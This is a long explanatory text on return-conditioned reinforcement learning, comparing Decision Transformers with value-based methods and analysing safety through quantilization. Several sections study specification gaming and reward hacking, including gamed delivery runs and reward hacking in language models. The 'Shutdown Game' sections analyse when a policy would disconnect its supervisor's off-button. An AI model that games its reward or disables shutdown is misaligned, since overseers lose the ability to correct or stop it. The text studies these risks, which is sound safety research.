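*Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* also notes as a limitation that the rule assumes a higher return is always more likely to come from an expert. This assumption can be badly wrong when luck affects returns. In the earlier gambling task, with κ = 10 and exact predictions, the rule would request a return of 5 about 71 per cent of the time, and each request would lead to the large gamble, the worst action available.

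## Generalisation from offline data compared with value-based methods

Asking for a higher return than any logged run earned can still be reasonable, because the parts of a better run may be spread over several mediocre ones. Combining those parts into one trajectory is called *stitching*. Value-based methods can stitch in principle, while return-conditioned policies mostly cannot, and this explains much of how the two compare on benchmarks.

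### A route that no run took

Suppose the delivery robot sometimes starts at the mail room and sometimes at the print room, and its log contains three kinds of run:

| Start | Route | Minutes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail room | Corridor | 12 | 8 |
| Mail room | Lobby after 2 minutes, then the long way round | 15 | 5 |
| Print room | Lobby after 3 minutes, then a short passage | 6 | 14 |

The best route from the mail room goes to the lobby and then through the short passage. It would take five minutes and give a return of 15, but no logged run took it.

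The robot doesn't find this route by conditioning on return labels. Mail-room runs have only two labels, 8 and 5. If asked for 8, the robot takes the corridor. If asked for 5, it goes to the lobby, but by the time it gets there the target has risen to 7, the label of the long way round. If asked for 15, the counting formula is undefined at the mail room because no run there has that label. Each label is the sum of all the reward that followed, so a bad ending lowers the label of a good beginning.

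Q-learning works on single steps. From the lobby, the short passage has a return-to-go of 17 and the long way has 7, so Q-learning values the lobby at 17, wherever the robot came from. Reaching the lobby from the mail room gives a reward of −2, so the first move towards the lobby is worth 15, compared with 8 for the corridor, and so the robot finds the best route.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a similar example to show that the limitation would remain even with unlimited data. A user could ask for a return of 5 at the mail room and then raise the target to 17 at the lobby, but only a user who already knew the best route would think to do this. Raising the target still fails for a Decision Transformer that has the earlier steps in its context window, because every logged run that reached the lobby from the mail room then took the long way.

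A trained network might still stitch by generalising, so they tested this with a simulated point that had to get round a wall to reach a goal. Some logged runs began at the starting position and moved up without reaching the goal, and others began on the left and reached it. RvS, which does not take earlier steps as input, did almost as well as the value-based methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely, because all its examples from the starting position kept moving up.

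When Brandfonbrener and colleagues added runs that went right from the starting position, RvS failed too and did no better than percentile cloning. It had apparently solved the easier version by copying the usual behaviour until it reached a place where conditioning on the requested return led it to the goal. TD3+BC, a value-based method that also imitates the logged behaviour, did poorly on the harder version as well, so using value estimates does not guarantee stitching in practice.

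### The 2021 comparison and its correction

The original Decision Transformer paper reported more favourable results. Chen and colleagues used nine logs of simulated running, hopping and walking robots from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and conservative Q-learning (CQL) averaged 63.9, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

Percentile cloning did about as well as the Decision Transformer when data was plentiful. On eight logs without expert runs, cloning the top 10 per cent averaged 56.7, compared with 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. On Atari, where they used only 500,000 steps of a log a hundred times as long, percentile cloning fell far behind on two of the four games:

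| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain cloning | Best percentile clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 108.2 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 16.0 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 72.7 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

A third task, Key-to-Door, tested whether a method could connect an early action with a much later reward. The agent passes through three rooms and earns a reward at the door in the last one only if it picked up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 runs of random moves, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time, behaviour cloning on the successful runs 95.1 per cent, and CQL 13.3 per cent. Some of the training runs were already complete successes, so the task required no stitching. CQL, however, had to propagate the value of the key back through a whole room, one step at a time.

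The advantage over CQL on the simulated robots did not last. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, pointed out that the 2021 paper appears to compare a Decision Transformer trained on a newer version of the D4RL datasets with CQL scores from an older version. They ran both methods on the newer version, and the order reversed. The averages below cover the same six logs:

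| Comparison | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 61.7 | 50.5 |
| Yamagata and colleagues | 54.0 | 72.5 |
| Yamagata and colleagues, all reward paid at the end | 54.7 | 7.5 |

The last row supports another finding from 2021, that CQL does badly when the whole reward arrives at the end of an episode. Both teams used only three random seeds, so small differences could be noise, but this difference is very large.

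### Mazes, pens and robot arms

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared two value-based methods, two return-conditioned ones and two kinds of cloning on a wider range of D4RL tasks. The value-based methods did better on most of them, most clearly on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. The logged behaviour there is very erratic, so a good policy has to combine parts of different runs. The robot's movements involve no chance, so luck cannot explain the gap.

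The Decision Transformer, which conditions on return, beat both value-based methods on a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen. The log held only 25 human demonstrations, which were good but not optimal. The value-based methods improved when they had 5,000 expert runs instead. They seem to need wide coverage of states and actions, while return conditioning needs at least some runs that are good from beginning to end.

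Bhargava and colleagues varied the rewards and the source of the data, with five random seeds for each result. The rows for the robot arm give success rates, with a reward only at the end:

| Task and data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots, usual rewards | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| Running robots, all reward paid at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robot arm, machine-generated runs | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
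| Robot arm, one skilled operator | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
| Robot arm, least skilled operators | 52.4 | 5.8 | 59.5 |

The drop in the second row somewhat overstates the weakness of value-based methods. Giving the whole reward at the end makes it depend on everything that happened earlier, which the final state may not include, but Q-learning assumes that reward depends only on the current state and action. The size of the drop also depends on the implementation, since this version of CQL did far better with delayed rewards than the one Yamagata and colleagues ran. But even on the version of the machine-generated robot-arm data with more frequent rewards, CQL scored only 35.2, compared with 89.6 for the Decision Transformer.

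Plain cloning performed best on all eight mixtures of human demonstrations. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that these demonstrations were good enough to imitate directly and too few for a transformer. Longer robot-arm tasks hurt cloning least and CQL most, but the Decision Transformer did best after Bhargava and colleagues added an equal amount of random behaviour to the data. A larger state, with 376 numbers instead of 11 or 17, hurt all three methods about equally.

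The Decision Transformer is a strong choice when the log contains complete good runs and rewards are rare, though with consistently good human data, plain cloning may be even better. A value-based method has the advantage when rewards are frequent or the log contains only pieces of good behaviour.

### What poor runs contribute

Return-conditioned policies train on the poor runs that percentile cloning discards, and the Atari results suggest that this matters when data is scarce. Plain cloning beat every percentile clone on all four games, even though it copied bad play along with good, so the extra examples must have helped more than filtering did. The Decision Transformer did better than plain cloning on three of the games, since it had both the extra examples and return labels that distinguished good play from bad.

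Bhargava and colleagues found a similar effect with human demonstrations. The Decision Transformer succeeded 53.5 per cent of the time when trained only on demonstrations from the better operators. Adding data from average operators raised this to 65.3 per cent, and adding data from the worst raised it to 72.2 per cent. Plain behaviour cloning stayed close to 80 per cent throughout. On Atari, five times as much data made the Decision Transformer's average score 2.5 times as high, while enlarging the network without more data did not help.

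Poor runs help much less if they contain little competent behaviour. In Key-to-Door, the failed runs consisted of random moves, and cloning only the successes worked as well as return conditioning. Poor runs also add little when there are already plenty of good ones. On the running robots, CQL reached its best score with about the top 5 per cent of the data, and the Decision Transformer with about the top 20 per cent. Adding worse runs beyond those points sometimes lowered CQL's score but never the Decision Transformer's.

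Theory does not settle whether percentile cloning or return conditioning should perform better. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that percentile cloning learns from fewer examples, but a return-conditioned network must learn how to act for every possible return, which is harder. Their error bound for return conditioning also divides by the return coverage, while the one for percentile cloning does not. A network can have a low average error over the whole log and still be wrong about the rare return that the user requests.

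### Adding value estimates to the labels

The Q-learning Decision Transformer uses value estimates to repair the labels and leaves the rest of the method alone. Yamagata and colleagues first train CQL on the log. They then go through each run from its end to its beginning and recompute the returns-to-go:

$$\hat R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\bigl(\hat R_t,\ \hat V(s_t)\bigr)$$

Here V̂(sₜ) is CQL's estimate of the return available from state sₜ. If the estimate is higher than the return the run actually earned from sₜ, it replaces that return in the labels of earlier steps. In the robot's log, the lobby is worth 17, so the first step of the long lobby run gets the label −2 + 17 = 15 instead of 5. If a user now asks for 15 at the mail room, the robot goes to the lobby, where the target of 17 matches the short passage. CQL is designed to keep its estimates low, so an estimate that exceeds the actual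 return should usually be trustworthy.

The method worked best in mazes, though not in all of them:

| Maze, rewarded only at the goal | CQL | Decision Transformer | Q-learning Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 96.0 | 19.5 | 54.2 |
| Medium | 35.9 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Large | 53.2 | 1.4 | 35.0 |

On the six robot logs with ordinary rewards, relabelling raised the average score only from 54.0 to 54.6. Yamagata and colleagues also removed the best runs from a hopping-robot log. CQL then usually scored higher than the best remaining run, while the Decision Transformer never did. The relabelled version did when enough good runs had been removed.

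*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes R²CSL, a method meant to achieve stitching without Q-learning. At each step, R²CSL sets the target to the highest return-to-go that any logged run obtained from the current state, instead of subtracting rewards from an initial target. Suppose the corridor took 16 minutes and gave a return of only 4. The highest return from the mail room would then be 5, so the robot would go to the lobby. There the target would rise to 17, so the robot would take the short passage.

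They prove that with exact probabilities this policy does at least as well as any ordinary return-conditioned policy whose target some logged run achieved. The argument relies on actions having fixed outcomes. The basic method also does not solve the original example, in which the corridor returned 8, because the highest label at the mail room still belongs to the corridor. For such cases, they relabel the runs repeatedly:

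$$g_t^{(k)} = r_t + \max\bigl(g_{t+1}^{(k)},\ f_{k-1}(s_{t+1})\bigr)$$

After k passes, the new label is g, and f is the highest label that any run had at the next state after the previous pass. One pass changes the lobby label to 15, which solves the example. With fixed outcomes, H − 1 passes over runs of H steps are enough to find the best policy that uses only logged actions.

Liu and colleagues present this as closing a theoretical gap between return conditioning and value-based methods, and their proof does close it for deterministic tasks. But the rule is nearly the same as the one in the Q-learning Decision Transformer, except that it uses the best label so far instead of CQL's estimate. Both take a maximum over possible continuations and pass it back to earlier steps, as Q-learning does. Taking the highest logged return is also risky when outcomes are random, because the target then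 comes from the luckiest run. In the earlier gambling task, the method would request a return of 5 and always take the large gamble. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad in random environments.

In practice, the method estimates a high percentile of the returns from each state, and the user must choose the percentile. In a point maze where 10 per cent of the runs reached the goal, the 95th percentile produced stitching but the 85th did not. When only 1 per cent of the runs reached the goal, the 90th percentile failed and the 99th worked. This is expected because a percentile that is too low corresponds to the return of a failed run.

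On the nine robot logs, RvS averaged 58.2 with the best of three fixed targets and 66.9 with learned targets. The Decision Transformer gained less, rising from 74.7 to about 76.5. Learned targets are therefore a useful replacement for guessed ones, even without a learned Q-function. However, they did not solve the harder mazes. On one medium-sized AntMaze log, the Decision Transformer scored 0 without learned targets and at most 3.4 with them. Adding a learned Q-function to the policy's training raised the score to about 50.

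### Letting a value estimate choose the action

Other hybrids use a value estimate to change the action itself. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains a critic, a second network that predicts the mean and spread of the returns that follow an action. The policy then learns from two penalties. One grows as its action moves away from the logged action, and the other grows as the critic's predicted return moves away from the requested return.

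Averaging over returns deals with luck, and the method came close to the best possible result on the lever task. Whether it provides stitching is less clear. The critic learns from the returns that runs obtained, so an exact critic would still value the lobby at 5 for a robot that came from the mail room. The method averaged 82.4 on the nine robot logs, compared with 77.7 for the Decision Transformer, but one hopping-robot log accounted for more than two thirds of the gain. Wang and colleagues also tuned more settings for their own method, by running the resulting policies.

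The Q-value regularised transformer (QT), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes further. As Yang and Zhang write it, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi(s,R) - a \rVert^2 - \eta\, Q(s, \pi(s,R))\right]$$

The first term keeps the policy's action close to the logged action a. The second rewards the policy for any action to which the Q-function gives a high value, with η setting the balance. Yang and Zhang's 2026 comparison includes QT, a related method called QCS, and their own Q-ALIGN DT:

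| Method | Average on nine robot logs | AntMaze, medium-sized |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 4.3 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 10.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 76.5 | 71.2 |
| QT | 89.8 | 78.6 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 81.6 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 85.6 |

Nearly all of the Decision Transformer's robot scores here match those published in 2021, so the comparison did not test every method afresh under equal conditions. The maze result is still hard to dismiss, because the Decision Transformer and implicit Q-learning are almost equal on the robot logs, where many runs are decent from start to finish, but 67 points apart on the maze, where the policy must stitch together parts of different runs. Every method that did well on the maze used a value estimate, though TD3+BC's low score there shows that the estimate has to be good.

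Chen and colleagues conjectured that the Decision Transformer needs no special safeguards because it never optimises a learned function and so cannot exploit that function's errors. The hybrids score better but bring back some of this optimisation, and with it some of the risk of exploiting errors, to different degrees. In the Q-learning Decision Transformer, value estimates affect only the labels. If the network fits the data exactly, an overestimate can make the policy choose the wrong logged action, but it cannot make the robot take the unused goods lift.

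Errors in the labels can make a policy much worse. On a walking-robot dataset with delayed rewards, CQL overestimated the value of many states, and relabelling with its estimates cut the Decision Transformer's score from 64.6 to 30.3. Making those estimates twenty times as conservative raised the score only to 46.9.

With the critic-guided method and QT, an overestimated value can draw the policy towards an action that is not in the data. Wang and colleagues warn of this and keep the imitation penalty to guard against it. They also stop training the critic early if its errors on unseen runs start to grow. QT and QCS are the two value-guided methods that followed requested returns less closely than the plain Decision Transformer. A user who wants the maze scores of QT and QCS has to trust a learned value function, much as a user of CQL does, and the imitation penalty is the main protection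 against that function's errors.

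## Gamed rewards and other rare but useful actions

A return-conditioned policy without a learned value function has no errors in value estimates to exploit, but the rewards in its log can also be wrong. Designers usually use a *proxy reward*, which rewards something they can measure in place of what they want. *Specification gaming* means scoring highly on the proxy in a way the designers did not want. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites an agent that learned to get a high score in a racing game without completing the course.

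Almost any proxy reward can be gamed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The paper proves that if an agent may follow any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it or the true reward is constant. The risk of gaming therefore depends on which behaviour the training method and the user's request select.

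### What a very high score is evidence of

Suppose the delivery robot earns its 20 points when someone scans the parcel's label. In 1 logged run in 1,000, the operator scanned a photograph of the label at the mail-room door and left the parcel there. That run took a minute and returned 19, so it passes any threshold that an honest run could pass. The share of gamed runs among those that pass depends on how often honest runs do:

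| Honest runs that pass | Honest passes per million runs | Gamed passes per million runs | Gamed share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 99,900 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 per cent | 9,990 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The log is the same in every row. If the user asks for a return above the threshold, the last column also shows how often the exact return-conditioned policy games the score. A pass probably came from an honest delivery if honest deliveries often pass, but probably from a photograph if they almost never do.

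Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this pattern *extremal Goodhart*. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people use it as a target, and in the extremal form this happens only at extreme scores. They distinguish it from regressional Goodhart, in which a high score is partly noise, as with the lucky gambles. They warn that extremal failures can arrive suddenly. A user who tested the robot at the 10 per cent threshold would see one gamed delivery in a hundred and could easily miss it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language model training, where a high proxy reward reflects real quality early on but stops doing so once the outputs become unfamiliar.

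Errors in a proxy can also vary continuously. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and study how the average of V among outcomes with U above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If X is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, and V is not, the average of V falls back to what it was without selection. If X has sufficiently thin tails and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without bound.

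A numerical example shows how different the two cases are. Let V follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The thin-tailed error follows the same curve, and the heavy-tailed one follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table gives the average true value among outcomes with exactly the requested score:

| Requested score | Thin-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error |
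|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

When the error in the score has thin tails, half of any extra score reflects true value. When it has heavy tails, requesting a higher score helps up to about 4, but going further undoes the benefit because a huge score is then most likely due to a huge error. The two language reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked thin-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. But the favourable result for thin tails also requires the error to be independent of the true value, and they doubt that this holds in practice.

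### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

The robot's table is an instance of a general rule, which follows from the formula for the exact policy. For two actions a and b in the same state,

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{P(b \mid s, \text{success})} = \frac{\beta(a \mid s)}{\beta(b \mid s)} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s, b)}$$

The first factor on the right is the *prior odds*, or how often the behaviour policy took a compared with b. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, or how much more often success followed a than b. The prior odds of a photograph are 1 to 999. When honest runs pass a tenth of the time, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the odds become about 1 to 100. When they pass once in a million runs, the ratio is a million and the odds become about 1,000 to 1.

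The likelihood ratio can never exceed one divided by the success rate of the ordinary action. A request that ordinary behaviour meets a tenth of the time can therefore multiply the odds of an alternative by ten at most, however well the alternative scores. (The safety guarantee for quantilizers rests on a similar limit.)

### Do human demonstrations keep the prior low?

Marks's safety argument in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* amounts to an argument about prior odds. People who know why they are delivering parcels rarely scan photographs of labels, so the policy would be unlikely to do it either, as with the vases. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* similarly argues that a predictor would produce something dangerous only if users conditioned it quite badly.

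The protection this gives depends first on the data. One gamed run in 1,000 is enough to dominate the response to an extreme request, and it is hard to be sure a large log contains none. Designers can delete the gamed runs they recognise, but if they could recognise all of them, they could also correct the reward. Even thorough filtering may not be enough. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) deleted every step that incurred a safety cost from 16 logs of simulated vehicles and robots, then trained ATAC, a cautious value-based method, on the rest. Its average safety cost stayed within the limit on only nine of the 16 tasks. The experiment did not include return-conditioned policies, which might do better or worse.

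The model also has to be accurate about actions that people never take, and ordinary training barely penalises errors about them. A model that gives a one-in-a-million probability to an action with a true frequency of zero has an almost perfect training loss. Suppose that action always meets the user's request, while honest behaviour meets it once in a million runs. By the rule above, the policy then takes the action about half the time, even though no person ever took it.

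Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that we should expect a good imitator to make this kind of error. In a situation unlike any in its data, an ideal Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions its demonstrators would never take, because it cannot rule them out. It should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour, meaning behaviour that a short program can describe, and maximising a reward is simple in this sense. Cohen and colleagues prove that once something unprecedented has happened, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying fairly close to the imitator. Their limit on the distance between the two does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and that number falls extremely slowly.

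They also trained a language model, Mixtral, by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from its original predictions. The trained model exploited the fact that the original still gave simple behaviour some probability, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. Maximising reward under such a penalty can raise the probability of a rare action much more than a request for an outcome that a tenth of honest runs achieve, so the theory is more worrying for extreme requests than for modest ones. They suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but no practical version exists to test.

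Marks anticipated part of this objection and conceded that a generative model might act in new ways when its inputs are new. As weak evidence to the contrary, Marks pointed out that DALL-E 2 and GPT-3 still produce normal-looking output from gibberish prompts. This evidence does seem weak for robots, because a normal-looking action in the wrong place can do damage. One reader replied that people keep away from vases, so a policy that strays close to one has no examples of what to do next. Marks also noted that gaming may not differ much from proper behaviour. Scanning a photograph takes nearly the same movements as scanning a parcel, so a small modelling error could be enough to cause gaming.

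Asking for a modest return limits the damage from both dirty data and an inaccurate model, but the user has to know which returns are modest. Capping requests at the best return in the robot's log doesn't help, because that return is 19 and only gamed runs earned it. Setting the request by percentile is safer, provided that gamed runs make up only a small part of the chosen fraction.

More informative labels could also help. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* compares a model conditioned on the sum of two scores, for niceness and correctness, with one conditioned on each score separately. A charming but wrong answer can still have a high sum, whereas separate labels let the user ask for both qualities. For the robot, a second label recording a signature at the office would distinguish real deliveries from photographs, but only because the signature measures something the scan does not.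 Splitting a proxy into parts that a gamed run satisfies equally well would not help.

### How quickly one gamed run spreads

Retraining can raise low prior odds. Marks and a commenter disagreed about how fast this would happen in an Online Decision Transformer conditioned on returns in the top 5 per cent of its last 10,000 episodes. Marks argued that if the model by chance found a way to game the score in one episode, its behaviour would change gradually, because the top 5 per cent holds 500 episodes and a policy that always gamed the score would predict the other 499 badly.

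The commenter thought that if rewards had clustered around 100 and a single episode earned 10,000, a capable model should revise its estimate of the possible rewards and might aim for 10,000 at once. Marks answered that the target comes from the stored episodes, not from the system's own choice, and that the network only imitates past episodes with that return.

Marks describes the algorithm correctly, but gradual change can still be quick. Assume that each round collects 10,000 new episodes, that gamed ones always land in the top 5 per cent, and that the policy imitates that fraction exactly. Each round then multiplies the gamed share by 20 until it fills the top 5 per cent. Marks suggested always drawing perhaps half of the training data from the original human episodes. If none of those is gamed, the multiplier falls to 10:

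| Round | Gamed share of new episodes | Gamed share with half human data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The human data delays the takeover but does not prevent it. To stop the gamed share from growing, human episodes would have to make up 95 per cent of the data. There would still be time to intervene, as Marks hoped, but people would have to notice the gamed episodes and mark them down before the third round. In the table, about 20 appear in the first round and 400 in the second.

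A fixed threshold would be less dangerous than the percentile that Marks preferred. As honest runs pass a fixed threshold more often, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 and gaming stops becoming more common. A percentile threshold rises with the data, so a strategy that always outscores the best honest runs keeps its advantage.

### The Shutdown Game

The same arithmetic can work in a designer's favour. Raymond Douglas, the first author of the padlock study, uses it in *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (2024) to argue that a return-conditioned policy need not resist being turned off. (An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down.)

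In Douglas's Shutdown Game, a player tries to get a high score in an Atari game while a supervisor holds a button that stops play and sets the reward to zero. The supervisor presses it in 1 per cent of games. The player can disconnect the button at any time without penalty. An agent that maximises its expected score should do so immediately, because even a 1 per cent risk of shutdown lowers that score.

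Suppose 1 in 1,000 logged players disconnected the button, and these players were otherwise no better than the rest. Disconnecting it raises the chance of success by a factor of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so conditioning on success raises the rate of disconnection only from 0.100 to 0.101 per cent. The policy can still play well, because good moves in the game itself may raise the chance of a high score many times over.

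The result depends on shutdown being rare, as varying the supervisor's habits makes clear:

| Games in which the supervisor presses the button | Likelihood ratio | Rate of disconnection after conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.01 | 0.10% |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 0.20% |
| 99 per cent | 100 | 9.1% |
| 99.9 per cent | 1,000 | 50% |

One commenter observed that such policies rarely deal with rare threats but can learn to deal with rare bottlenecks. Ignoring rare threats can be a problem. In Douglas's example, 99 per cent of the players in a log press a button that has a 1 per cent chance of destroying them, and a policy conditioned on winning would press it too. Likewise, if a delivery robot's operators usually skipped a brake check that prevents an accident in one run in a hundred, the robot would also skip it.

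Douglas presents the game as a cute example and warns that it probably stops working if the supervisor needs two actions to shut the player down. Once the supervisor has taken the first action, the risk of shutdown is no longer 1 per cent. If the second action always follows, every logged player who succeeded from that point must have disconnected the button, so under the rule the conditioned policy will disconnect it with certainty.

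The training data matter just as much. If skilled players disconnected the button more often than unskilled ones, a request for a high score would lead the policy to imitate skilled players, including their habit of disconnecting the button, whether or not it raised their scores. Data from an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would be worse, because that agent might already have learned to disconnect the button.

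The main objection in the discussion concerns scores that nobody has yet achieved. Suppose the supervisor has a 1 per cent chance of pressing the button at each step, and a certain score takes 1,000 steps to reach. A player who leaves the button connected survives that long about 4 times in 100,000. The likelihood ratio for disconnecting at the start is about 23,000, and a policy conditioned on that score disconnects the button 96 per cent of the time.

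Douglas replied that even a model that "understands" what an action achieves may not take it if the action is unlikely. That is true when the action's advantage is small, but here the advantage is large enough to outweigh the action's low prior probability. If a user requests a score outside the log, the outcome depends on how the network generalises. The commenter expected users to request such scores, by accident or on purpose, and some of them may be nearly impossible to reach without disconnection.

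Another reply pointed to retraining, which builds up the advantage of disconnecting the button because players who do so are slightly over-represented among the winners in every round. If each round multiplies the odds by 1/0.99, going from 1 in 1,000 to even odds takes about 690 rounds. The retraining theorem implies that an idealised policy would get there eventually. But a move that doubles the chance of success makes the same change in odds in 10 rounds, so competent play could arrive long before disconnection became common. The commenter had suspected that the policy would have learned to disconnect the button by the time it played reasonably well.

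With finite data, the rare habit could easily vanish from the data before then. In 10,000 games, about 10 players would disconnect the button. Chance would change that number by about 3 from one round to the next, while the expected gain per round is only 0.1. Even if disconnection vanished from the data, a real network would probably still give it a tiny probability.

Douglas also suggested lowering the policy's *temperature*, which makes likely actions more likely and unlikely ones rarer. Halving it from its normal value of 1 would reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of an action to about one in a million. This would help when small chances of disconnection add up over a long game, but it would also suppress any rare move that the game required.

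### The shortage of direct tests

Very few experiments, if any, have put gamed runs in a log and then asked a return-conditioned policy for a high score. The closest is another part of the study by Li and colleagues, who trained 1,200 Decision Transformers on simulated robot tasks. For some they used the true rewards. For others they replaced every reward with zero, with a random number or with its own negative. They then requested a return from the top 10 per cent of the log according to whichever rewards the policy had trained on, and scored the resulting behaviour by the true reward:

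| Log | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, mediocre policy | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Hopping robot, agent in training | 84.0 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| Walking robot, mediocre policy | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| Walking robot, agent in training | 56.3 | 53.9 | 62.0 | 53.5 |

With negated rewards, the worst runs have the highest returns, so a policy that followed its labels should have hopped or walked badly. On most logs, the trained policy did about as well as it had with the original rewards. Wrong rewards clearly hurt on only one log in the table, which was recorded while an agent was learning to control a hopping robot. The runs in that log varied more, so there were more differences for the labels to capture.

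This result is weak evidence that return conditioning resists bad rewards. A simpler explanation is that the labels had little influence on the policy trained on these logs, in which case the user could not have steered it with correct rewards either. Li and colleagues also edited the logs with wrong rewards to remove the steps in which a robot fell, and did not test how much this alone helped the Decision Transformer. More importantly, the experiment gave wrong labels to ordinary behaviour, so the logs contained no specification gaming, in which bad behaviour earns a high score.

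Tests of other methods show what a more direct experiment could look like. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) trains agents by ordinary reinforcement learning on a small cleaning task with a known gap between the proxy and the true reward, so the effect of a remedy on that gap can be measured exactly.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a method closer to asking for a top score, in which many answers are generated and the one that a proxy rates highest is kept. In some settings, the true reward rose with the number of answers and then fell. The fall was more pronounced when the proxy had learned from noisy labels, and more apparent when it had learned from fewer examples. A softer selection rule with a well-chosen setting kept the true reward almost level after its peak. The robot's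 photograph would cause the same problem. If 1 answer in 1,000 games the proxy and always gets the highest score, picking the best of 10 selects a gamed answer about 1 per cent of the time, and picking the best of 1,000 does so 63 per cent of the time.

Marks proposed several tests in 2022. One would train a return-conditioned policy offline on human play in a small gardening game, where an agent can put a bucket on its head instead of watering the tomatoes. It would check whether the policy avoids this trick at first, and how suddenly the policy adopts it after starting to learn from its own episodes. Another test would check whether a return-conditioned policy discovers a known exploit in Qbert that yields unlimited points. A commenter suggested adding artificial exploits to NetHack, a difficult dungeon game with plenty of room for improvement beyond imitation, and counting how often a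 policy finds and uses them.

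## Return conditioning as quantilization

Because direct tests are scarce, much of the safety case for return conditioning rests on its resemblance to a quantilizer. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. There is a mathematical limit on the harm a quantilizer can do, and a return-conditioned policy shares that limit only under some conditions.

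### Taylor's bound

A quantilizer has a base distribution γ over actions, a utility function U and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction q of γ's probability, and samples from them in proportion to γ. With q = 1, it imitates γ. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches an agent that always takes the best action that has nonzero probability under γ. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them.

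Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Discarding the other actions multiplies the probability of those that remain by 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that U leaves out, such as broken vases, and assume that it is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

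A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If human operators cause £1 of damage per 100 deliveries on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most £10 on average, and one with q = 0.01 at most £100. The designers don't have to know c, but they have to trust that its average under γ is low.

No agent with the same guarantee has higher expected utility than a quantilizer. If an agent took some action a with probability above γ(a)/q, that action might be the only one with any cost, and the guarantee would fail. An agent with the guarantee must therefore keep the probability of every action within this cap. The best it can do is give the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows, starting from the top, which is what a quantilizer does. A maximizer has no cap, so if it always takes an action that γ takes once in a million times,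 its expected cost can be a million times γ's.

### Percentile cloning as a quantilizer

Percentile cloning applies the same rule to whole trajectories. The behaviour policy supplies the base distribution, the return serves as the utility, and cloning the top 10 per cent of runs approximates a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the match is inexact because the log is only a sample from the base distribution and the trained network only roughly reproduces the runs it imitates. A network that makes a rare action too likely can exceed the cap.

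Carey tested this kind of quantilizer on three tasks in which the proxy reward differed from the true reward in a known way:

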